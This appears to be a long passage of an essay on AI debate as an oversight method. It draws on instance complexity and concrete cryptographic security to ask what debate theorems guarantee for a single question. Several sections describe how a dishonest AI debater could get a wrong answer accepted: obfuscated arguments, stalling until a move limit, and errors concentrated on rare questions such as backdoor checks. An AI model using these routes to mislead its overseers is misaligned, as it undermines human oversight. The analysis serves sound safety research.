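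Some questions have much shorter programs than this. Suppose the question is whether x is prime, and x has a million digits and ends in 4. A program can answer "no" for every even number above 2 and "don't know" for the rest. It is only a few lines long, however many digits x has, which fits how easy the question is.

Ko and colleagues prove that, if the time limit is slightly relaxed, the instance complexity of a question x is at most a constant more than the length of the shortest program that quickly prints x. This limit holds because a program can store x with its answer. They call a question intrinsically hard if its instance complexity is close to this limit. In that case, no fast and reliable method for any part of the family answers the question with a program much shorter than one that memorises it.

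Ko and colleagues prove that every family that is hard for exponential time, such as chess on n by n boards, has infinitely many such questions when the time limit is polynomial. Lutz, Mhetre and Srinivasan went further in *Hard Instances of Hard Problems*, showing that almost every question in almost every exponential-time family has close to the maximum instance complexity, with "almost every" defined in a technical sense. Ko and colleagues also conjectured that hard questions exist far more generally. Kummer (1994) refuted the version of this conjecture with no time limit in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*.

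Instance complexity is still low for a hard question that has a short description, because a short program can store the answer. For example, a short program can recognise the starting position of standard chess, print "yes" or "no", and print "don't know" for every other position on every size of board. Either the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is correct, so the instance complexity of "Can White force a win from the starting position?" is low, however hard chess is to solve. Similarly, a 40-bit question can't have an instance complexity much above 40 bits, no matter how much work it takes to answer.

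The measure also depends on the programming language. Ko and colleagues show that switching from a suitable standard language to another saves at most a constant number of bits, apart from a modest change in the time limit. This constant doesn't matter in a theorem about infinitely many questions of growing length, but with one question of 800 bits, a constant of 1,000 bits could account for the whole measurement. For example, someone could design a language with a one-letter command for that question and its answer.

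Finally, like complexity classes, instance complexity depends on the choice of family. For example, it is very low for every question in the family of empty Hex boards, because the answer is always "yes". The measure helps explain what it could mean for a single question to be hard, but it is much less useful for assigning a number to a particular question, especially as Ko and colleagues suspect that no program can compute it in general.

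### Collisions that exist but that nobody knows

A hash function turns a string of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-1, once a standard hash function on the internet, produces 160-bit fingerprints. Many security systems rely on nobody being able to find a collision, a pair of different strings with the same fingerprint.

There are 2¹⁶¹ − 1 strings of up to 160 bits but only 2¹⁶⁰ fingerprints, so collisions must exist. Some short program therefore has a collision written into it and prints it immediately. If "secure" meant that no fast program prints a collision, no hash function would be secure.

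In 2017, researchers at Google and at CWI, a Dutch research institute, published a collision for SHA-1. A program that prints this collision had always existed mathematically, but until then nobody could have written it down.

Cryptographers usually avoid the problem by picking a hash function at random from a large family. An attacker's program then has to work for most members of the family, so it can't rely on one stored collision. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, objects that this doesn't describe practice. The US standards agency NIST published SHA-1 as one fixed function and never said that it had drawn the function at random from a family.

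Rogaway suggests keeping the single function and changing the form of the theorem. The theorem should give an explicit procedure for turning any successful attack on a larger system into a collision, instead of stating that no collision-finding program exists.

Digital signatures are one of his examples. Software often signs a long document by computing its fingerprint and then signing that. Suppose someone has a program A that can ask for signatures on documents of its choice and then, with probability ε, forges a signature on a new document. Rogaway writes out two programs that run A:

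- One computes the fingerprints of all the documents that A asks about and compares them with the fingerprint of the forged document. If two different documents match, it has found a collision.
- The other succeeds if there is no match. The forged signature is then on a fingerprint that nobody has signed, so the program has broken the underlying signature method.

The success probabilities of the two programs add up to at least ε, and neither takes much longer than A. So anyone who can forge these signatures can also find collisions or break the underlying method. This conclusion holds for one fixed hash function, even though a program that prints a collision exists. Rogaway points out that such a theorem is useful for as long as people don't know how to solve the underlying problem. If an explicit proof shows that anyone who can forge a scheme's signatures can also factor huge numbers, and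 people need another 100 years to learn how to factor them, the scheme is safe from forgery for those 100 years.

### Concrete security

Rogaway's theorems also give explicit running times and probabilities. This style, called concrete security, grew out of dissatisfaction with asymptotic proofs. In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (2000), the full version of a 1997 conference paper, Bellare, Desai and colleagues compare asking only whether a reduction is polynomial to asking only whether a problem is in P. Both are good questions to start with, but people who use a system need more detail.

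Bellare and colleagues consider attackers who run for at most time t and see the encryptions of at most q messages, with a limit on the total number of bits. They then bound the attacker's advantage, which is how much better the attacker does than someone who guesses. They include the length of the attacker's program in t, so a large table stored in the program counts toward the limit. They count messages separately from running time because genuine encrypted messages are usually harder to get than more computation.

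One of the methods they analyse is cipher block chaining, which cuts a message into blocks of l bits and encrypts them one after another with a block cipher. Suppose an attacker with comparable resources has an advantage of at most ε against the block cipher itself. After s blocks, the attacker's advantage against the whole method is at most

2ε + (s² − s)/2ˡ.

The older cipher DES has 64-bit blocks. After about 8 megabytes, or 2²⁰ blocks, the second term is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. After about 34 gigabytes, or 2³² blocks, it is about 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. With 128-bit blocks, the second term after 2³² blocks is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. An engineer can use this formula to decide how much data to encrypt before changing the key.

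Bellare and colleagues also found that counter mode, another common method, has a bound of just 2ε. They describe attacks that come within a constant factor of the bounds for both methods, so the difference is not just a weakness of the proof. An asymptotic analysis would miss this difference because both methods are asymptotically secure.

### Attacks that nobody can find

Concrete security usually relies on a conjecture about a basic component, for instance that no attack on it takes fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, argue that many of these conjectures are false, even though the components are safe to use.

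One example is P-256, an elliptic curve used in many security systems. An attacker needs about 2¹²⁸ additions of points on the curve to recover a secret key from a public key. The standard method takes long pseudorandom walks from point to point until two of them meet, which reveals the key.

If the attacker already has a table of the end points of about 2⁸⁶ earlier walks, a new walk starting from the victim's public key has a good chance of running into one of those walks, and the attack takes only about 2⁸⁶ additions. But building the table takes about 2¹⁷⁰ additions, roughly four trillion times as many as the standard attack.

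Nobody will ever build this table, but a program that contains it exists. The usual definition covers every program that stays within the limit on running time and doesn't count the work of finding the program, so by that definition P-256 offers only about 2⁸⁶ security. Counting the program's length as part of its running time doesn't help, because the table's length is about the same as the attack's running time. Bernstein and Lange describe similar attacks on other standard systems, including the cipher AES-128.

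They consider several ways to repair the definitions and recommend two. The first measures an attack by the area of its hardware multiplied by its running time, so the hardware that stores a huge table counts for the whole attack. By this measure, the table gives no real advantage against P-256. The second counts only constructive attacks, which excludes a program that nobody can find.

They recommend against going back to infinite families of ciphers. They explain that an earlier proposal of this kind gives up on defining the strength of AES itself. Similarly, if the only available guarantee were about a family of questions, an overseer with one question would have no guarantee about that particular question.

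### A template for a concrete debate statement

A debate theorem could take the same form as these results in cryptography. For a given family of questions and a largest size n, it might read:

> The stated strategy takes at most t operations on any question of size at most n. If one debater uses it to defend the right answer to such a question, no opponent limited to t operations can get the wrong answer accepted with probability greater than δ. The judge answers at most m questions, each of length at most l.

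For example, suppose t is 10¹⁵, m is 20, l is 2,000 characters and δ is 0.01. These numbers are invented. If each of the judge's questions takes five minutes, a person could judge the debate in under two hours. An overseer who uses the protocol for 1,000 questions will accept at most ten wrong answers on average, even if the opponent is as effective as the limit allows, and can decide whether that is good enough.

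The theorem has to give the honest debater's strategy explicitly. If it only stated that a winning strategy with t operations exists, the strategy for a single question might consist of stored statements that nobody knows how to find, like a collision in a hash function. The judge's instructions also have to be the same for every question the theorem covers, and too short to contain a table of answers. The number of operations t should include the length of each debater's program, so that any answers stored there are counted.

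Counting opponent programs that nobody can find does no harm if a proof shows directly that no program with t operations can succeed, because the result also covers the programs people can build or train. The difficulty that Bernstein and Lange describe arises when the proof relies on a conjecture, for example that no program with t operations can break a certain cipher. It would then be better to follow Rogaway and give an explicit procedure that turns any debater who wins with a wrong answer into an attack on the cipher.

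The probability δ must be taken over random choices made during the debate, such as which of a debater's statements the judge checks, or over chance variation in the judge's answers. It must not be an average over questions, because a protocol that is right about 99 percent of the questions in a family may be wrong every time about the one question an overseer has.

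## What a debate proof guarantees about the question being debated

The theorem people usually quote from Irving and colleagues, that debate can decide every family of questions in PSPACE, doesn't help an overseer with one question. The proof is more useful because it describes a procedure that people can run on a question of any size, consisting of a rule for the judge and a winning strategy for whichever debater is right.

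### From the proof to a single question

An overseer who relies on the proof for a particular question is making roughly this argument:

1. The overseer fixes the judge's rule before anyone knows what the question will be.
2. For every possible input, the debater with the right answer has a strategy that wins under this rule, whatever the opponent does.
3. The overseer can write the question as one of these inputs without changing its answer.
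4. The debaters play well enough that the one with a winning strategy does win.
5. So the debater with the right answer wins, and the overseer can accept the winner's answer.

The argument doesn't involve a complexity class or a growth rate. It is valid, so its conclusion is true if its premises are. Only one premise, that a winning strategy exists, can be proved mathematically.

### A rule that comes before the question

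The judge's rule has to be fixed before the question is chosen, because otherwise a judge program with the answer written into it would satisfy the theorem. The overseer would need to know the answer to pick the right program, and if they picked the wrong one, the debater defending the wrong answer would always win. Training with such a program would reward both debaters for giving the stored answer, whether or not it was true.

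In the prime-counting debate, Alice states how many primes there are up to 2ⁿ and Bob disputes her total. OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists the correct totals for every n from 0 to 92. A judge with this table can answer any of those questions without a debate. The judge in the proof doesn't need to know any totals, and follows the same rule at n = 93 as at n = 92.

For a human judge, the rule is a written instruction, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." This instruction contains no answers, but people may not apply it as the proof requires. In the prime-counting debate, a single wrong number at the end loses the whole debate. Irving and colleagues want human judges to be equally strict, so that a debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, but they worry that people will find this unnatural.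 If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still side with Bob. Judges may also reject a sound argument because they already believe its conclusion is false. Either way, the judge isn't following the rule in the proof, so the debater with the right answer may have no winning strategy.

### Counting primes below 16, 2¹⁰⁰ and 2³⁰⁰

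There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven, with four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows that there are only two from 8 to 15, so he disputes that count. Alice now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the second range. She claims that 12 and 13 include one prime and that 14 and 15 include another. Bob disputes the last pair, and Alice says that 15 is the prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5, so Alice loses after four halvings. She could have put the error somewhere else, but she couldn't have removed it, because if both halves of a range are counted correctly, their total is correct too.

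This reasoning works for every range, and it has no hidden constant. Growth rates only matter for what the strategy costs.

For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, reaching a single number takes 100 halvings. The range contains about 1.9 × 10²⁸ primes, so the judge subtracts numbers of at most 29 digits, once per round. A person who took a minute for each subtraction could do them all with a pencil in under two hours. The judge then tests one number of at most 31 digits for primality, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

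The debaters have much more to do. Alice needs the exact count at every midpoint, and so does Bob, or he can't tell which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues cite a 1987 method by Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko, whose running time grows roughly as the square root of the range. In *Computing π(x)*, a step is one elementary arithmetic operation on whole numbers up to x. If the hidden constant factor is one, counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, steps. Alice has to state the total and 100 midpoint counts, so she needs at most 101 counts, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ steps. Listing all the primes would take more than 10²⁸ steps. *A Note on Algorithms for Computing p_n* (2025) still gives the square root as the best known growth rate.

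In practice, the constant is much larger than one. Büthe (2014), in *An improved analytic Method for calculating π(x)*, recalls that mathematicians at first considered the 1987 method impractical because its constant was so large. Büthe's improved version took 40,000 processor hours to count the primes up to 10²⁵. The square root of 10²⁵ is about 3.2 × 10¹², so each "step" took about 46 microseconds, enough time for tens of thousands of simple operations. At the same rate, one count up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take about 14 million processor hours, and 101 counts would take a million processors two months. This estimate is probably too high, since Büthe writes that more precomputed data would have shortened the run considerably.

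Growth rates have also been poor predictors of which method is fastest at the sizes people have reached. Hirsch, Kessler and Mendlovic (2022) presented another square-root method in *Computing π(N)*, but reported that the record for counting primes was set with an older method whose time grows as N^(2/3). With all constants set to one, the older method would need about 100,000 times as many steps as a square-root method at N = 2¹⁰⁰.

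The largest counts on the records page of primecount, a program for counting primes, go up to 2⁹² and 10²⁹, and such runs often take weeks or months. The range up to 2¹⁰⁰ is about 13 times as large as the range up to 10²⁹. If time grows as the two-thirds power of the range, one count would take about five times as long as the record. The debate needs up to 101 counts, although the last ones are quick because a debater can test the numbers in a short range one by one. The honest strategy at 100 bits would therefore take a great deal of computation, but it is conceivable.

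At 300 bits, the debater with the right answer still has a winning strategy but can't carry it out. The judge's work is tedious but manageable, with 300 rounds instead of 100 and numbers of up to 88 digits. But each count takes a debater 2¹⁵⁰ steps (about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵), again with the constant set to one. A computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about three billion times the age of the universe for one count.

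### Turning a real question into an input

"How many primes are there below 2¹⁰⁰?" is already a precise mathematical question. For most oversight questions, somebody first has to write instructions for how to reach the answer and which judgments to ask people for.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay about the model in which human judgment is a black box, discusses an AI system that drafts laws. It cites the precedent of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted New York laws that gave him enormous power, without the legislators who passed them realising how much. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a bill of 400 clauses does something similar, and writes a simple program that asks a person, for each clause, whether it gives any official an unexpected power. But the power might come from a definition in clause 12 combined with an exemption in clause 310,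 while every clause is harmless by itself. The program's answer is then "no", so the debater who says "no" has the winning strategy. The debate correctly determines the program's answer, but that answer is wrong about the bill.

A program would need 79,800 questions to cover every pair of clauses and 10.6 million to cover every group of three. It would be better to let the debater who answers "yes" name the clauses that work together, so that a person only has to read those. The debate theorems also cover this kind of question, but the overseer has to think of asking it.

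A more basic objection is that some of an AI system's reasoning may not break down into steps that people can judge. The essay's reply relies on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgment and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, the version that people can check should be only polynomially longer. By the essay's own account, that may still be far too long. For example, if the AI system takes a million steps and the checkable version takes the cube of that, the debaters have to deal with 10¹⁸ steps. A model may also have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, and fully justifying that rule could take an argument as long as the data.

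The reply is even weaker for a single question, because any two numbers of steps are related by some polynomial. For example, 10⁶⁰ is the tenth power of 10⁶. An overseer therefore can't use the thesis to infer how long the checkable version of one particular argument is.

The judge also needs access to the relevant facts. If a question includes an image too large for anyone to take in, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it, but this works only if the debaters can't lie about what they reveal. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin.

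Chance causes a different problem, because the halving argument needs every step to have one correct result. Suppose the question is what typically happens when someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, and Alice describes a run of 100 heads. Each toss is plausible, so Bob can't point to a wrong step, but the whole run has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. Irving and colleagues note that making the random numbers part of the question restores the proof, but they doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially if small differences early on have large effects later.

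### Debaters who make mistakes

The 2018 theorem is about optimal play, which Irving and colleagues say no practical system can achieve. They hope that debaters who play almost optimally will also be honest, but admit that this hope is far from a solid argument.

In the prime-counting debate, Bob can lose by making a single mistake. Suppose Alice's total is wrong and she puts the whole error into one half at every split. If Bob ever disputes the half with the correct count, Alice can tell the truth from then on and win. If he finds the half with the error 99 percent of the time, he wins only 37 percent of debates with 100 rounds and 5 percent of those with 300. To win 99 percent of the 100-round debates, he can make only about one mistake in 10,000 choices.

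If Bob can't count primes over long ranges, he has to guess. Suppose he can count them exactly only in ranges of up to 2⁴⁰ numbers. In the debate about 2¹⁰⁰, he then has to guess correctly 59 times in a row, which happens about once in 6 × 10¹⁷ debates.

At 300 bits, Alice can lose even if somebody has given her the correct total. She can't compute the count for the lower half, so she estimates it. The estimate will almost certainly be a little off, which makes the count for the upper half wrong by the same amount in the other direction. Bob can dispute either half. The same thing happens at each later split until the range is short enough to check number by number, and then Bob can show that her count is wrong. She would have lost in the same way with a wrong total, so the verdict isn't evidence about whether her total was right.

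Here, Alice's honest answer is "I don't know." Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward debaters who admit ignorance and can defend the admission, for example by showing that the debate is too short to settle the question. The theorem doesn't include this option.

Debates also need opponents of similar strength, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. Irving and colleagues would use the same neural network for both debaters. They acknowledge that training could still go in cycles in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then can win by lying for a while.

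A debate can fail even when the debaters are perfectly matched. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate in which Alice claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a standard test to learn quickly that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice divides the possible factors into intervals and claims of each interval that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which one he would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time if the number is large enough. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either. If the smaller factor has 1,024 bits and Bob repeatedly halves the range, picking a half at random each time, he has about one chance in 10³⁰⁸ of reaching that factor.

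An argument like this, with a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can locate, is called an obfuscated argument. In this example, the judge could run the primality test, but in general there may be no such test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier debate experiments. These arguments are a serious problem for the transfer argument because Alice can use them to get a wrong answer accepted even if she has no advantage over Bob.

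### Every question or most questions

The 2018 theorem covers every individual question, but it assumes perfect play. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for debaters with limited computing power. In this protocol, Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims instead of having to pick out the false one. However, its guarantee holds only on average over questions.

The developers choose a distribution of questions for training. If the theorem's conditions hold and training reaches a suitable equilibrium, Alice correctly answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions drawn from this distribution. With ε = 0.002, that is more than 99 percent.

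The theorem doesn't limit which questions Alice gets wrong, so they may all be of the same kind. If one kind of question makes up a share s of the distribution, her error rate on it could be almost 5ε/s, or 100 percent if s is less than 5ε. Suppose one question in 200 is about whether a piece of code contains a backdoor. With ε = 0.002, Alice could be wrong about every one of them without contradicting the theorem. This matters because the questions that most need a reliable answer are often unusual. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that they don't prove the judge can tell who is right on every question.

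An overseer could try to avoid this by choosing a distribution that always produces the one question at hand. The theorem then guarantees the right answer at equilibrium. But the proof requires a Bob whose probabilities Alice can't distinguish from the truth, and it constructs him with a procedure that uses the true answers at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that this procedure "cannot be run". For a single question, Bob's program could have the right probabilities stored in it, just as a judge's program could have the answer stored in it. The proof shows that such a Bob exists, but the overseer would still have to find him through training.

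Li and colleagues give a debate protocol with a guarantee for each individual question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, wrote in the July 2026 version of their paper on the same class of problems that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, if Alice's answer is wrong, she loses a single run of the debate with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever she does. Here d is the number of levels of subclaims, and ρ, the stability parameter, limits how easily errors in subclaims may overturn a claim. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the probability is at least 1/64 per run, so about 300 runs catch a wrong answer with 99 percent probability.

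The probability comes from Bob's random choice of subclaims, so the bound is the same for the backdoor question as for any other. Bob doesn't have to know where the flaw is, because he uses the structure of Alice's argument to work out how often to pick each subclaim. This makes it much easier for him to satisfy the assumption about good play.

A guarantee that holds for every question can still be too weak to use. In the prime-counting debate, if Bob chooses halves at random, he also has a guaranteed minimum probability of catching any wrong total, but when the debate is about the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰, that minimum is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

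The new guarantee is also weaker for right answers. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can break her claim into subclaims that she can answer, and small errors don't overturn the claim. Suppose she correctly says that most of 99 studies support a drug, and exactly 50 do. One flawed study would change the result, so her argument is too fragile and she loses with ρ = 4. A wrong answer has at most a 1 percent chance of surviving 300 runs, but an answer that loses may still be right.

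These bounds apply only to questions that the AI systems debate. Irving and colleagues intend debate mainly as a training method, and note that a trained system can answer a question without debating it. An overseer who wants Li and colleagues' guarantee for an important question has to run the debate on that question as many times as the bound requires.

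## How many rounds a debate needs

Theorists mainly care whether the limit on a debate's length grows with the size of the question. In a table by Irving and colleagues, any fixed number n of statements corresponds to level n of the polynomial hierarchy (the first level is NP), and a number that grows polynomially with the size of the question corresponds to PSPACE.

In the vacation debate, two statements are enough however many destinations there are, as long as the judge can compare any two of them. Alice has to name the best destination, because otherwise Bob can name a better one and win.

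Most theorists believe that each level of the hierarchy is larger than the one below it, so that no fixed number of statements is enough for all of PSPACE. This is a claim about how the number of statements grows with the size of the question, and it doesn't determine how many statements a single question needs. Suppose one protocol always takes 1,000 statements, and another takes as many statements as the question has symbols. In the table, the first belongs to a level of the hierarchy and the second belongs to PSPACE, but on a question of 100 symbols the second takes only 100 statements.

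Even for infinite families, the table holds only for debates in which the judge stays silent until the end. In other games, the judge asks each debater private questions. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian with showing that one round of such questions and answers gives exactly PSPACE, while polynomially many rounds give EXPTIME, so PSPACE doesn't by itself require long debates. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) lists the power of a fixed number of turns, from three upwards, as an open question. Feige and Kilian's method, however, relies on algebra, like Shamir's, so it isn't available when the computation includes human judgments that nobody can write out as a formula.

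### Halving a computation

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues spelled out the halving protocol for any computation, including one that asks people questions. It works like the halving debate in the PSPACE proof. At first, the whole computation is in dispute. In each round, Alice writes down the program's *configuration* (the contents of its memory and its current position) halfway through the disputed stretch, and Bob picks which half to dispute next. When only one step is left, the judge checks it and checks that all of Alice's configurations are well formed.

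(One line of the published protocol swaps the two halves, which would send the debate into the half that Bob accepts. The proof uses the half he disputes.)

For example, suppose a program stores one digit. It starts with 1, and at each step it doubles the digit and keeps only the last digit of the result, so it goes through 2, 4, 8, 6 and then 2 again. After eight steps it holds 6, but Alice claims that it holds 8.

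Alice says that the digit is also 8 after four steps. Four more steps do lead from 8 back to 8, so the second half of her story is correct and Bob disputes the first half. Alice then says that the digit after two steps is 2. The later part is correct again, because 2 becomes 4 and then 8, so Bob disputes the first two steps. Alice truthfully says that the digit after one step is 2, which leaves her defending the claim that doubling 2 gives 2, and the judge rejects it. Three rounds were enough for eight steps, because each time Alice made half of her story true, the error was in the other half.

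For a computation of T steps, the published protocol gives the number of rounds as O(log T), but its rules determine the exact number, which is how many times T must be halved to reach one step. There is therefore no hidden constant. A computation a thousand times longer needs only about ten more rounds.

The judge can also save rounds by checking more than one step. If the judge can run about 1,000 steps on a computer, a debate about a trillion steps can stop after 30 rounds instead of 40. This is less attractive if many of the judge's 1,000 steps are questions that people must answer.

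Some questions that look simple need halving too. To settle a dispute about the average of a million measurements, Irving and colleagues would have the debaters narrow the dispute to smaller and smaller sets until a single measurement is left. If each set is half the size of the previous one, this takes 20 rounds, and the debaters must describe each set in a way the judge can understand. Halving doesn't work if the steps have random results, and the protocol Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for that case takes one round per step.

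To test in practice whether a debate is long enough, Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind near the end, the debate isn't working. The test suits ordinary arguments better than halving, because the judge of a halving debate has no reason to favour either side until the disputed stretch is short enough to check.

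### The length of the messages

The number of rounds is small partly because Alice's messages are long. Each one has to contain a complete configuration, including everything in the program's memory. The table shows how much she writes if the memory holds 1,000 characters (less than a page) or 100,000 characters (a long report). It counts one configuration per round and ignores the few extra characters that record the program's position.

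| Steps in the computation | Rounds | Text with 1,000 characters of memory | Text with 100,000 characters of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 20,000 characters | 2 million characters |
| 1 billion | 30 | 30,000 characters | 3 million characters |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 40,000 characters | 4 million characters |

At 1,500 characters a minute, a person could read 40,000 characters in about 27 minutes, but 4 million would take 44 hours. A computer can do most of this reading, because checking that a configuration is well formed is routine. Dispute games already in use on blockchains avoid most of the text by exchanging short fingerprints of the memory.

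The memory a computation needs depends on the subject. In the prime-counting debate, Alice only has to state one count per round. In a review of the medical literature, the configuration might have to include notes on every study read so far.

Long debates may also be hard to follow even if each message is short. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can only understand three consecutive statements at a time. They note that the PSPACE theorem still holds for such a judge if the statements have polynomial size, but they worry that people would find this way of judging unnatural and make more mistakes. The halving protocol would also have to change, because when only one step is left, one end of it may come from Alice's latest message and the other from the beginning of the debate. Alice would have to repeat both ends of the disputed stretch in each message,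 which triples her text.

### Splitting into more than two parts

Alice can shorten the debate by giving more than one intermediate configuration per round. If she splits the disputed stretch into k equal parts, she writes k − 1 configurations and Bob picks one of the k parts. The number of rounds falls to the logarithm of T to base k, rounded up. For a trillion steps and 1,000 characters of memory, the trade looks like this:

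| Parts per round | Rounds | Alice's text per round | Alice's text in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 1,000 characters | 40,000 characters |
| 10 | 12 | 9,000 characters | 108,000 characters |
| 100 | 6 | 99,000 characters | 594,000 characters |
| 10,000 | 3 | about 10 million characters | about 30 million characters |
| 1 million | 2 | about 1 billion characters | about 2 billion characters |

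Halving each stretch needs the least text, but splitting it into ten parts looks like a good compromise, since that cuts the rounds by 70 percent with less than three times as much text. With more than ten parts, the amount of text rises steeply. To finish in r rounds, Alice has to split each stretch into about T^(1/r) parts.

Fewer rounds also give Bob fewer chances to make a mistake. If he has a 99 percent chance in each round of picking a part that contains an error, he makes no mistakes in 67 percent of 40-round debates and 89 percent of 12-round debates. This assumes that choosing among ten parts is no harder for him than choosing between two.

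Kol and Raz prove a similar trade-off for games with private questions. Their motivating example is a customer who sends the same computation to two competing cloud companies, at least one of which is reliable. The computation is a circuit with s gates and depth d, where the depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. With r rounds, the number of bits the parties exchange is d^(1/r) times some power of log s.

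Suppose the depth is a million and the extra factor is one. One round then takes a million bits, two rounds take 1,000, and three take 100. But the factor could easily outweigh these reductions. For a trillion gates, log s is about 40, and if the power were three, the factor would be 64,000. So the formula describes how the number of bits changes with the number of rounds, but an overseer can't calculate the number of bits from it.

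### Writing out the whole computation

Cross-examination goes to the other extreme and needs only one exchange, however long the computation is. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2023, Alice writes a complete transcript of the computation, with one bit for each step. Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks that step by looking up its entry and the few earlier entries it depends on.

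The transcript takes 125 kilobytes for a million steps and 125 gigabytes for a trillion. A computer can store that, and the judge only has to read a tiny part of it. But Alice must not be able to alter the transcript after Bob makes his challenge, or she could correct the entry he names.

The complete transcript can be shorter than the combined messages in a halving debate, because the transcript records only one bit per step, whereas each halving message repeats the whole memory. For a million steps, 20 configurations add up to more than the transcript once the memory exceeds 50,000 bits, or about 6,000 characters. For a trillion steps, the threshold is about 3 gigabytes of memory. Halving therefore saves text on long computations with little memory, while cross-examination needs fewer rounds and less text when a computation uses a lot of memory for its length.

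In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compared two ways of debating the output of a circuit. In the first, the debaters walk from the circuit's output towards its input. At each gate, one of them points to the incoming wire that supports their answer, until they reach a single bit of the question, which the judge can look up. The number of moves equals the circuit's depth. In the second, Alice writes down the value at every gate and Bob names a gate with a wrong value, so the length of the text matches the size of the circuit.

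For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the walk takes about 1,000 moves of one bit each, and the judge reads all of them. Cross-examination takes slightly more than a million bits, but the judge reads only 23. A judge who reads at most 23 bits never needs a debate of more than 2²³ rounds (about 8.4 million), because there are only a limited number of places such a judge could ever look, and the debaters can skip the other rounds.

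Cross-examination of this circuit takes more than a million moves under the 2026 paper's count, in which every bit is a move, but it would be a single exchange under the 2023 paper's count. The number of rounds therefore means little without the length of the messages.

The two formats can be combined. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the proof is wrong and the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they argue until only one logical inference is left. Since Alice said this was the *first* mistake, she has accepted everything before it, so she can't keep rejecting earlier statements. If the proof has 100,000 lines, she can name a line in one message, while halving would take 17 rounds to reach it. The remaining inference may contain terms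 the judge has never seen, and Irving and colleagues leave open whether people can reliably check such inferences.

### Typical Go games and the longest possible ones

In the protocols above, the number of rounds can be calculated in advance. This is harder if the debate is a game of variable length. For example, two debaters can settle whether a Go position is a win for Black by playing it out, while the judge checks that the moves are legal and counts the score. The debate lasts as long as the game.

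Professional games are fairly short. In a collection of about 50,000, the average was 211 moves and the longest was 411. Forum user macelee (2021) reported one with 431 moves in *The longest professional game*.

The rules allow far longer games. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) shows how to construct games on the ordinary 19 by 19 board that last more than 103 × 2¹⁵⁴ moves, or about 2.4 × 10⁴⁸. (Irving and colleagues cite an earlier version for games of over 10⁴⁷ moves.) At one move a second, such a game would take more than 10⁴⁰ years.

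The construction divides the 361 points of the board into 103 for Black, 103 for White and 155 shared points, each of which touches both players' areas. At each stage, either Black's stones cover Black's area and some of the shared points, or White's stones cover White's area and the remaining shared points. The players go through all 2¹⁵⁵ ways of choosing some of the shared points, changing one point at a time. About half of these changes must each be followed by a switch of the board from one colour to the other. To make the switch, the player who is taking over fills 103 points of their own area and then captures all the other player's stones. No position repeats, so the rule against repetition never ends the game.

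Neither player in these games is trying to win, and each keeps passing so that the other can continue. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to how long a debate between competent players would last. A limit of 500 moves would have been enough for every professional game mentioned here.

But professional games may suggest too low a limit, because many end early when a player resigns. In the same collection, resigned games lasted 186 moves on average, compared with 257 for games that the players finished and counted. A debater who can avoid losing by stalling until the limit has no reason to resign. To set the limit, an overseer needs to know how long the losing side can hold out against a strong opponent, and neither the professional average nor the constructed games give that number.

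The number of rounds also depends on which protocol the debaters use. A program could decide the position by searching every line of play of up to 400 moves. With up to 362 choices per move (361 points or a pass), there are up to about 10¹⁰²³ lines. If the debaters repeatedly halved that search instead of playing the game, they would need about 3,400 rounds, and neither of them could work out what the search's memory would contain halfway through.

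### Questions that are too deep for the limit

Suppose the limit is 100 moves and the losing player can hold out for longer. Irving and colleagues propose letting Alice plead ignorance by claiming that the game will go on too long to settle in 100 moves. The debaters then play to test her claim, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within the limit, he has shown that the question could be settled and that Alice's plea was wrong. Otherwise, the judge accepts her plea.

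This works because a 100-move debate can settle the question "Can Bob force a win within 100 moves?" If both debaters play perfectly, Bob wins if the answer is yes, and otherwise Alice survives.

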